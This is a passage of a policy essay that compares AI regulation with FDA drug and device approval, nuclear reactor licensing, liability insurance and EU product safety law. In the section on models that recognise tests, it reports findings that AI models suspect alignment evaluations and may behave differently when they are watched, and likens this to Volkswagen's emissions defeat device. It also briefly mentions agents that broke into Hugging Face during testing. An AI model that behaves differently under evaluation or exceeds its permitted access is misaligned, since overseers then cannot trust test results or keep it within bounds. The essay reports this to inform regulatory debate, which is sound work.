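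General law may fill some of these gaps. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". Masnick, Frye and Cushing point out in *negligence* that the hard part is deciding which person. If the user asked only for a cheap flight and the developer never intended a break-in, a law about intentional hacking may not apply to either of them. Negligence could still apply to a developer that gave the agent more access than was safe. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties.

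If courts do settle on product liability, it will gain its own defenders. In August 2026 the San Francisco judge appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the ChatGPT plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. These lawyers' firms will spend years building the cases, and would have good reason to fight any later attempt in Congress to give AI developers immunity like that in Section 230.

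## Drug approval: whether a test made for single products fits general ones

Product liability applies after a product has hurt someone, whereas the main check in drug law is premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean this kind of approval. But a general-purpose AI model, unlike a drug, has no fixed list of uses, and developers keep changing it.

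### How approval came about

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but companies did not need permission to sell them. In 1937 the chief chemist of the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

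Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes this scandal as the catalyst for the modern FDA. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The rule was weaker than today's, because a company could normally start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Thalidomide led to the next change. From the late 1950s, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which ended automatic approval when the FDA raised no objection and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as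 well as safe.

Thalidomide was unsafe, but nobody doubted that it worked as a sedative. The 1962 drug amendments also covered effectiveness because Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and already had a bill that required proof of it. Legislators in a crisis turned to an existing draft, as they had with atomic energy in 1946.

The FDA then had to apply the new test to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Raising the standard for new products was much quicker than applying it to old ones. A similar delay would matter for AI models whose weights anyone can download and keep, but less for models that companies replace every few months.

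### What a drug company has to prove

The company that applies for approval, known as the sponsor, bears the burden of proof and pays for the tests. It first tests the drug on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to try it on people. In Phase I, the sponsor usually checks for basic toxicity in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. In Phase II, it tests doses and looks for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and in Phase III it tests safety and effectiveness in hundreds or thousands more. The sponsor sends the results to the FDA in a large dossier, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the sponsor may not promote it for those uses.

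Drug trials can miss rare harms because they include a limited number of patients. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering some harm, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The trial can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, which could mean hundreds of cases once millions of people take the drug.

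The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It collects reports of side effects and can demand further trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. This monitoring is the weakest part of the system. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

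### Medical devices and the legal test of likeness

Congress treated most medical devices differently. In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive had injured thousands of women, Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk and required full premarket approval for many in the highest class. But many devices were already on sale, and the maker of a nearly identical new one would have had to wait for approval while its competitors kept selling. Section 510(k) of the drug law therefore lets the FDA clear a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, known as its predicate.

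This makes analogy the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if these differ, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The statute specifies which resemblances matter, whereas the justices in *Aereo* had to decide that themselves.

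Once the FDA has cleared a device, a company can use that device as the predicate for another. Suppose one program displays scans, the next measures tumours on them, and a third flags tumours that look dangerous. Each might reasonably count as equivalent to the one before, even though the third is clearly different from the first. A company with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997 for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. This route requires evidence about the device itself, so the law can deal with cases where no analogy fits.

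Section 510(k) is good evidence that a borrowed test can survive criticism. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which the FDA had asked to review the process, recommended replacing it. The committee objected that a new device's equivalence to an old one shows little about safety if nobody properly assessed the old one. The FDA declined to replace the process and still uses it for most devices. It has survived partly because it is convenient, since requiring full trials for every new thermometer would be unreasonable.

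### What AI devices descend from

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 (96.7 percent) went through 510(k) and three through full premarket approval. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share for 2024, when 159 of 168 devices went through 510(k) and the other nine through De Novo.

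Almarie and colleagues also identified each device's main predicate. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 (35 percent) contained no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) similarly reports that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 came from a device without AI in the first generation. Neither figure gives the share of whole chains that contain no earlier AI. The 2023 study also reports that the AI's task often changed along the chains in radiology, and describes this as a safety concern.

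*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined 24 intensive-care devices that the FDA had cleared under 510(k), and found that each typically differed from its predicate in small ways, such as a new algorithm or the exclusion of children. But three had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

A comparison with a device that contains no AI can miss failures specific to AI. A model trained on scans from one hospital may do badly on scans from another, a problem that an ordinary image viewer doesn't have because it isn't trained on data. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission. The search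 relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials, and a program that helps a radiologist spot fractures hardly needs a trial of its effect on mortality. The 2023 study found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. The evidence shows a large gap in knowledge about these devices more than a large number of injured patients.

Companies also have a strong reason to find a predicate. In 2024 the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo, so a company that said its product had no predicate could expect to wait more than twice as long. If an AI law let developers skip the full test for a model "substantially equivalent" to an approved one, they would have the same incentive to describe each release as a minor update. Even if each model resembled the one before it, after five releases people could be using one with abilities that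 no regulator had tested.

### Updates approved in advance

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but software makers want to keep improving their products. The FDA allows for this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress explicitly authorized in December 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For instance, it could retrain a program on images from a new scanner if the new version passed the agreed tests.

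To guard against drift, Congress lets a later device use as its predicate only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one that the company has since changed under its plan. The same rule would be sensible in any AI law that allows updates, because each new product would then be compared with a version that a regulator has examined.

So far few companies use these plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 percent, and suggest that manufacturers are unsure what the FDA expects, though the plans were also new. A more basic limit is that a company can describe only the changes it foresees. The maker of a scan reader knows roughly what the next version will do, but developers of general-purpose models often discover what a new model can do only after training it.

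Generative AI has made the FDA reconsider its approach even within medicine. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper asking for advice on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The discussion paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output matters, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports this in principle.

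A chatbot that explains a leaflet would score low on those two scales, and a system that orders treatment for patients would score high. The scales are probably a better guide to general AI than a list of intended uses. But using them still requires knowing what a mistake would lead to, which is far easier in a hospital than in everything else people do with a chatbot.

### The case for approving AI models

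The lawyer Andrew Tutt first made a detailed case for approval in 2016, in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that criminal and tort law could not adequately regulate complex algorithms, and that some classes of algorithm should need a federal agency's approval before sale or distribution. The agency would classify algorithms by their design and potential for harm, require trials for the dangerous ones and restrict their use.

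Tutt's analogy relies on the fact that people can use both drugs and AI models without fully understanding how they work. Doctors have often prescribed drugs this way, and a clinical trial can test a drug without explaining it, by comparing outcomes for people who take it and people who don't. Developers can't fully explain how their models produce answers, so a test based on results is appealing for AI too.

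Approval requirements also lead companies to learn more about their products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute adds that a rich technology firm can budget for fines, but a drug company can't sell a new drug without approval. According to Carpenter and Ezell, this power works well on established drug companies because they earn most from their newest products and will need the regulator's approval again, so they have good reason to cooperate with it. The same is probably true of AI developers, whose older models lose customers quickly.

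*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring approval because delaying one general model could slow progress across the whole economy, which is potentially worse than delaying a treatment for one disease. It adds that large firms have the money for lawyers and long waits, unlike start-ups and university laboratories. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* also opposes such a system. The argument about delay is strongest for models only slightly better than those on sale, and weaker for a model with a dangerous new ability, because the harm could also spread across the economy.

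The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI approval agency to serve the largest companies and punish politically unpopular ones. Yet Cato considers the informal American system of 2026 worse in some respects. After Anthropic widened access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce the ban, so it shut the models down for weeks. Nobody outside had seen a standard that the models failed. A statute would have required officials to give public reasons and allowed the company to appeal. Without formal approval, the government may in practice hold a veto with no rules, and Cato wants Congress to limit it.

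### Where frontier models don't fit

Carpenter and Ezell define approval as mandatory tests combined with a veto based on their results. They argue that approval works for drugs because of several conditions, many of which regulators, insurers and the medical profession built over decades.

| What approval relies on | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
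| Known companies | Sponsors with staff who deal with the regulator | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Measurable harms | Familiar ones, such as liver damage | Some that nobody has yet imagined |
| Visible tests | Trials that the FDA knows about in advance | Mostly tests inside the developer's own company |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a drug unnoticed | Large training runs may show up through their use of computing power |

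The third row is the hardest to fix because nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people will ask a general model to do next year, whereas a trial of a diabetes drug can recruit people with diabetes. AI tests are inexpensive to run, so a developer could run 3 million test conversations where a drug company can recruit 3,000 patients. By the same formula as before, no failures in 3 million conversations would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but only if those conversations were a fair sample of real ones. If they weren't, running more of the same tests would make the result look more precise without correcting the bias.

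A regulator could test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, without limiting the model to a fixed list of uses. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests to the stress tests regulators give banks, which cover only the disasters someone has thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

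Without a stated use, a regulator also can't weigh a product's benefits against its risks. The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because untreated cancer is worse. An AI regulator could not make that comparison for a model that writes poems, finds software flaws and tutors children. It could borrow the safety test of 1938 without the effectiveness test of 1962, but it would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable without knowing the benefits.

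Frequent updates add to the problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, by mid-November. A review of Fable 5 that took the median time for 510(k), the quick route, would have ended in early November, shortly before the model was superseded.

Approval before release can also come too late, which is a problem for proposals such as the MONITOR Act. A failed drug can be stored without hurting anyone, but an AI model can cause harm before it is released. A thief could copy it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Drug law offers a partial precedent for requiring approval earlier, since a sponsor needs permission to begin human trials as well as to sell. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications or running the data centres involved.

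They don't rule out approval, but suggest that regulators could learn what to test for through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, much as the FDA began without a veto over most drugs. They also admit that waiting is flawed because the worst harms may be hard to recover from. *Certified Safe* (2024), a more detailed proposal, responds to this by listing three urgent preparations and four others that governments should pursue before they apply approval to frontier models. The FDA took 56 years to go from removing bad drugs to requiring proof that drugs work, and the case for starting early depends on whether AI regulators will have nearly that long.

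### A product that can recognise the test

A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

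A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure whether behaviour does change. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. They found strong signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that treats a situation as a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk because it treats the consequences as unreal.

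In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96 percent of the time, only 120 of 3,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't. If it fails none of those 120, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, but nobody can yet replace it with a measured figure. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this problem undermines evaluations as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models get better at hiding what they have noticed.

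Car regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could find the code and courts could punish the people responsible. An AI model, however, might learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

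The AI equivalent of a road test is watching models in ordinary use. That would shift much of the work from approval to monitoring afterwards, the part drug regulators do least well. The AI Security Institute also finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Release in stages

Utah is trying an approach that combines approval with monitoring. In October 2026 it approved a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). The state added it alongside pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

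A doctor's role shrinks in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

This resembles trial phases, except that the patients are ordinary customers. If the doctor finds no serious errors among the first 100, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, and after 500 it is probably below 0.6 percent. Those limits would be far too loose for a drug that could kill, but reasonable for an acne cream. An error that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably appear only in the last stage, when the doctor sees just a sample.

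The pilot works as a test because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments for one condition, so the doctor can recognize a bad prescription. A developer could also release a general model to 100 customers, then 500, then everyone, but the most dangerous use might be one that none of the first 500 had reason to try.

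## Nuclear licensing: whether rules written for one design fit the next

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first show that the reactor would stay safe if equipment failed. In the United States, many of the detailed rules for showing this were written for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool their cores. Some of these rules make no sense for a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. An AI law written around today's language models could likewise contain rules that make no sense for whatever replaces those models.

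### From state monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly on reactors by allowing private companies to build and run nuclear power stations with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could do both. Congress split the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975.

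One of the most drastic parts of the original law was therefore among the first to be removed. The commission lasted 28 years, and its 1956 licensing rules, known as Part 50, are still in use. According to the NRC (2026), the only other set of rules for licensing new reactors to appear in the next seventy years was Part 52, issued in 1989.

### What an applicant has to show

Under Part 50 a company needs a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it. Part 52 lets it apply for both at once.

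The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* on a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, sets out the steps for a construction permit. The applicant, a subsidiary of TerraPower, submitted a preliminary safety report on the design and its response to accidents. NRC staff checked the report against the 1954 act and the agency's rules, and separately studied the reactor's environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, gave its own opinion. The five commissioners then held a hearing, which the act requires even when nobody objects. They asked nine written questions and, without repeating the analysis, decided whether the staff's findings had reasonable support in logic and fact.

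The applicant doesn't have to prove that an accident is impossible. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) of another plant, Long Mott in Texas, the staff found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would meet its safety requirements with an adequate margin. The NRC can also issue a construction permit while technical questions remain open. At Kemmerer, nobody yet knows enough about what would happen if hot sodium leaked into the molten salt that stores the plant's heat. The company must settle that question before it can run the reactor, and NRC staff proposed that it report on its research every year.

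Licensing in stages works for reactors because an unfinished one normally contains no fuel. It would be less reassuring for AI, because a partly trained model can already be used.

### Water rules for a sodium reactor

In most light-water reactors, the cooling water is under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes as steam and the core can overheat. The NRC therefore requires an emergency system that can supply more water, and a prescribed analysis to show that the system would work. TerraPower's reactor uses sodium coolant at low pressure and does not rely on injecting more in an emergency. TerraPower's *Regulatory Exemptions* (2024) explains that the required analysis "cannot be performed" because its criteria apply only to light-water reactors.

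Another rule lets a plant operate without a system for detecting accidental chain reactions in stored fuel if the uranium is enriched to no more than 5 percent. TerraPower wanted to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. It argued that its storage would still prevent a chain reaction, which was the purpose of the limit.

The NRC can grant an exemption from a rule if the exemption is lawful, creates no undue risk and is consistent with national security. The applicant must also show special circumstances, for instance that applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose. Officials therefore have to consider what a rule is for, whereas Judge Bourquin looked only at the wording when he decided that a car was not a wagon.

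TerraPower asked for four exemptions. The NRC granted three, deferred one to the operating licence stage, and added another on its own initiative so that the company could use a newer way of classifying safety equipment. One of the three concerned the applicant's finances and was unrelated to the reactor's use of sodium as a coolant.

The applicant also wrote its own design criteria, because the NRC's general criteria set minimum requirements for ["water-cooled" plants]. An earlier review for the NRC had concluded that slightly more than half of the general criteria could apply to other kinds of reactor, and that the rest needed changing or replacing.

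The rules were not always so closely tied to water-cooled reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission issued permits for gas-cooled reactors in 1962 and 1968, according to ANS's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. It adopted the general design criteria in 1971 and the emergency cooling criteria a few years later, when nearly all its applicants were building light-water reactors. A neutral law can come to favour one design because officials write the details for the applications they receive. An AI regulator that spends its first years testing chatbots could easily write rules that fit chatbots better than other kinds of AI.

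### A framework for any reactor

In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to create, by the end of 2027, a "technology-inclusive" framework that could apply to any type of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reinforced the order. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, well before the deadline but more than seven years after Congress asked for it. Companies can choose between Part 53 and the older rules.

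Part 53 relies less on prescribed equipment and more on results. It gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often a chain of failures would occur. Suppose a pump fails once in ten years, and two independent backups each fail once in every thousand times they are needed. All three would fail together about once in

10 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10 million years.

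If a single flood could disable both backups, this answer would be far too optimistic.

Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) warns that applicants will have more freedom but also more analysis to do and defend. Some of the new freedoms reveal assumptions built into the old rules. For example, loading fuel at the site used to mark the change from construction to operation, but Part 53 lets a manufacturer load it at the factory and ship the reactor with the fuel inside.

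A rule about results should also survive changes in AI better than a list of tests for language models would. Some researchers have proposed "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. But nobody has failure rates for an AI model's safeguards comparable to those nuclear engineers have from decades of records on pumps and valves. A model that deliberately evaded its safeguards might also defeat several at once, as the flood did. Even if such a law remained suitable for many years, it could be very hard to apply today.

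Rewriting the rules also let the government change things that had little to do with reactor design. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, requiring a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. Under the order, the agency was to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The draft of Part 53 had required a programme to limit public exposure on that principle, but the final version does not. The NRC said its general radiation rules were enough.

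The agency is also revising much of the older framework. It proposed separate rules for very small reactors in May 2026 and a broad overhaul of its existing reactor rules in September. The NRC explains that a rule it finalized in October lets applicants rely on earlier reactor approvals and tests by the Energy and War Departments. Contested hearings often took years, but most should now finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the agency narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

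### Rules, cost and demand

The NRC issued the Kemmerer permit three weeks before it approved Part 53. It was the agency's first permit for a commercial power reactor that did not use light water, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026). The staff finished the review in just under two years, nine months early, and credited a small core team, more use of audits and shorter paperwork.

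In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a gas-cooled plant, on an 18-month schedule (Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026)). That application also used the old rules, Part 50. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, a speed the agency has already reached under Part 50. The officials also hope that Part 53 could halve the cost of applying, but nobody has been able to test this yet.

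Badly fitting rules don't seem to be the main obstacle to new reactors, because companies have also built few light-water reactors, the type the rules were written for. Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor of any kind approved for construction in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). Two light-water reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had their licences by 2012, but they opened seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. NuScale got NRC approval for a small light-water design, then cancelled its first American project in 2023 because costs had risen and too few utilities wanted the power. Cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity had already made new nuclear plants unattractive for years.

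Fuel has also been a problem. TerraPower announced in 2022 that its reactor would be at least two years late because Russia had been the only commercial source of the more highly enriched uranium it needed.

Safety rules make nuclear plants more expensive. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Licensing can also be slow even when the rules fit the design. Utility Dive reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which wants to build a small light-water reactor, might not get an operating licence until 2031 or early 2032 on the NRC's generic schedule.

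The mismatch probably cost developers of new designs some money and perhaps a few years. It may also have discouraged companies that never applied, though nobody can count them. But cost and weak demand better explain why so few reactors of any kind were built. AI developers have plenty of customers, so a badly fitting licensing rule would hold them back much more visibly, and they would press for changes sooner and be unlikely to wait seven years.

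### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

People who propose licences for AI models often point to reactors, but nuclear history has many other uses in the debate. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that apply nuclear history to AI, and followed up their reference lists. She included the 43 works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

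| Problem area | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, so AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead (Ord) |
| International security | "Chips for Peace", in which countries regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stay out (O'Keefe) |
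| International institutions | An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Domestic safety regulation | Affirmative safety (Wasil and colleagues) |

Critics object that AI has too little in common with nuclear technology because it is software with many uses, developed mostly by private companies. Hatz answers that many works comparing the two don't depend on a close similarity. Some draw on concepts such as deterrence, which help describe how the two cases differ. Others use nuclear history as a warning, and a policy that would fail for AI can be as instructive as one that would work. Radical proposals from the 1940s also widen the range of options people are willing to discuss.

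This is a good argument for drawing ideas from nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear law, because a legislature that copies a licensing regime also adopts the duties it imposes. Hatz's review also can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because she chose works that use it to make recommendations. She finds the works on domestic safety "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks, but the long wait for Part 53 is a reason for more caution.

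### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Such a body would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards.

The IAEA opened in 1957 with far less power than the Baruch Plan had proposed for an international atomic authority. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, publishes safety standards and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not license reactors and can't order a country to shut one down. Its inspectors can go only where a country has agreed to let them.

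Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the same five can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency has adapted after some failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from it until the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the agency introduced a stronger form of inspection that countries could accept voluntarily.

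Much of the literature in Hatz's review expresses doubt that this model would suit AI. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, companies move faster than international bodies, and governments disagree about the danger. According to one work she cites, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

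The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, two of the five countries that the treaty exempts from compulsory inspection. A close copy of the IAEA might help stop dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, but it would do little to restrain these two.

### Counting chips like uranium

Nuclear inspectors work partly as accountants. At each site they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

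A small gap may be a measurement error, but a large one could mean that someone has taken material for a bomb. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb.

Some researchers want to monitor advanced AI chips in a similar way. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Inspectors could count chips, but a hidden stock would be harder to detect than hidden nuclear material because chips aren't radioactive. The same chips can also either train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot.

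A trained model is even harder to track with this kind of accounting. Stealing plutonium shrinks the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the equation shows nothing missing. Every chip could be accounted for while a copy of the most dangerous model trained on them was on a laptop in another country.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. If the computation needed halved every year, after five years a developer could match today's most closely watched model with about 3 percent of the computation. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their limit, and each reduction would cover more harmless users.

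Another researcher in Hatz's review, Baker, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed, if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods before they need them. That could help detect large new training runs, but it would not recover a model that had already leaked.

### Insurance against a catastrophe

Nuclear law also offers a way to pay for disasters. In the 1950s insurers could not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build plants that might bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the companies' liability and guarantee some money for victims.

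The scheme now has two layers. An operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the whole industry contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress must decide what to do about any further damage. The insurance covers suppliers as well as the operator, and after a serious accident victims normally do not have to prove negligence.

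In a 2024 paper that Hatz reviews, Cristian Trout proposes a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI accidents. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Victims could then claim without working out whether the developer, the user or a firm in between was at fault. Having to work that out is a serious obstacle under product liability. If developers also shared the cost of one another's accidents, each would have a reason to care how safely its rivals worked.

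The shared layer would be hard to copy because there are so few frontier developers. Five companies paying $166 million each would raise $830 million. To match the nuclear total, they would have to pay about $3 billion each. Even that might be far too little, since the Japanese government in 2016 put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than $180 billion. Any limit on liability leaves the public to bear the costs above it, which weakens the developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents.

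A limit on liability could also outlast the reason for it. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to help a new industry through its first ten years, but it has renewed the act every time since, most recently in 2024, and the limit will now apply until the end of 2065. The government's monopoly on reactors ended after eight years, partly because companies wanted to enter the business. The limit has been easier to keep because every company that entered gained from it.

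## Product safety law and compute thresholds: how quickly AI laws are dating

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mostly product safety law, the framework that covers toys, lifts and machinery in Europe. It also sets a compute threshold, measured in the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California and New York have adopted their own thresholds. These laws are recent, but parts of them already fit AI less well than when legislators wrote them.

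### How European product safety law works

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to write technical specifications into the law. Every member state had to agree, so rules for a single product could take years. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach, under which the law sets only essential requirements. A toy for children under three, for instance, must not have parts small enough to choke on. Standards bodies work out the details, such as the dimensions of a test cylinder that the parts must not fit into.

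Once the European Commission lists one of these harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show another way that its product is safe. Before it is sold, a product must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Most toy makers do this themselves, but makers of riskier products such as lifts must pay a "notified body", an outside tester approved by a national government. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the product. National authorities can test products already on sale and order their withdrawal.

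This template already lets engineers update a standard without changing the law, a feature that supporters of revisable laws want. But someone has to write the standards first, and they can't do that well without knowing what the product is for.

### Sorting AI by its use

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most software alone. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already covers, such as software that controls a lift. Others are used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control.

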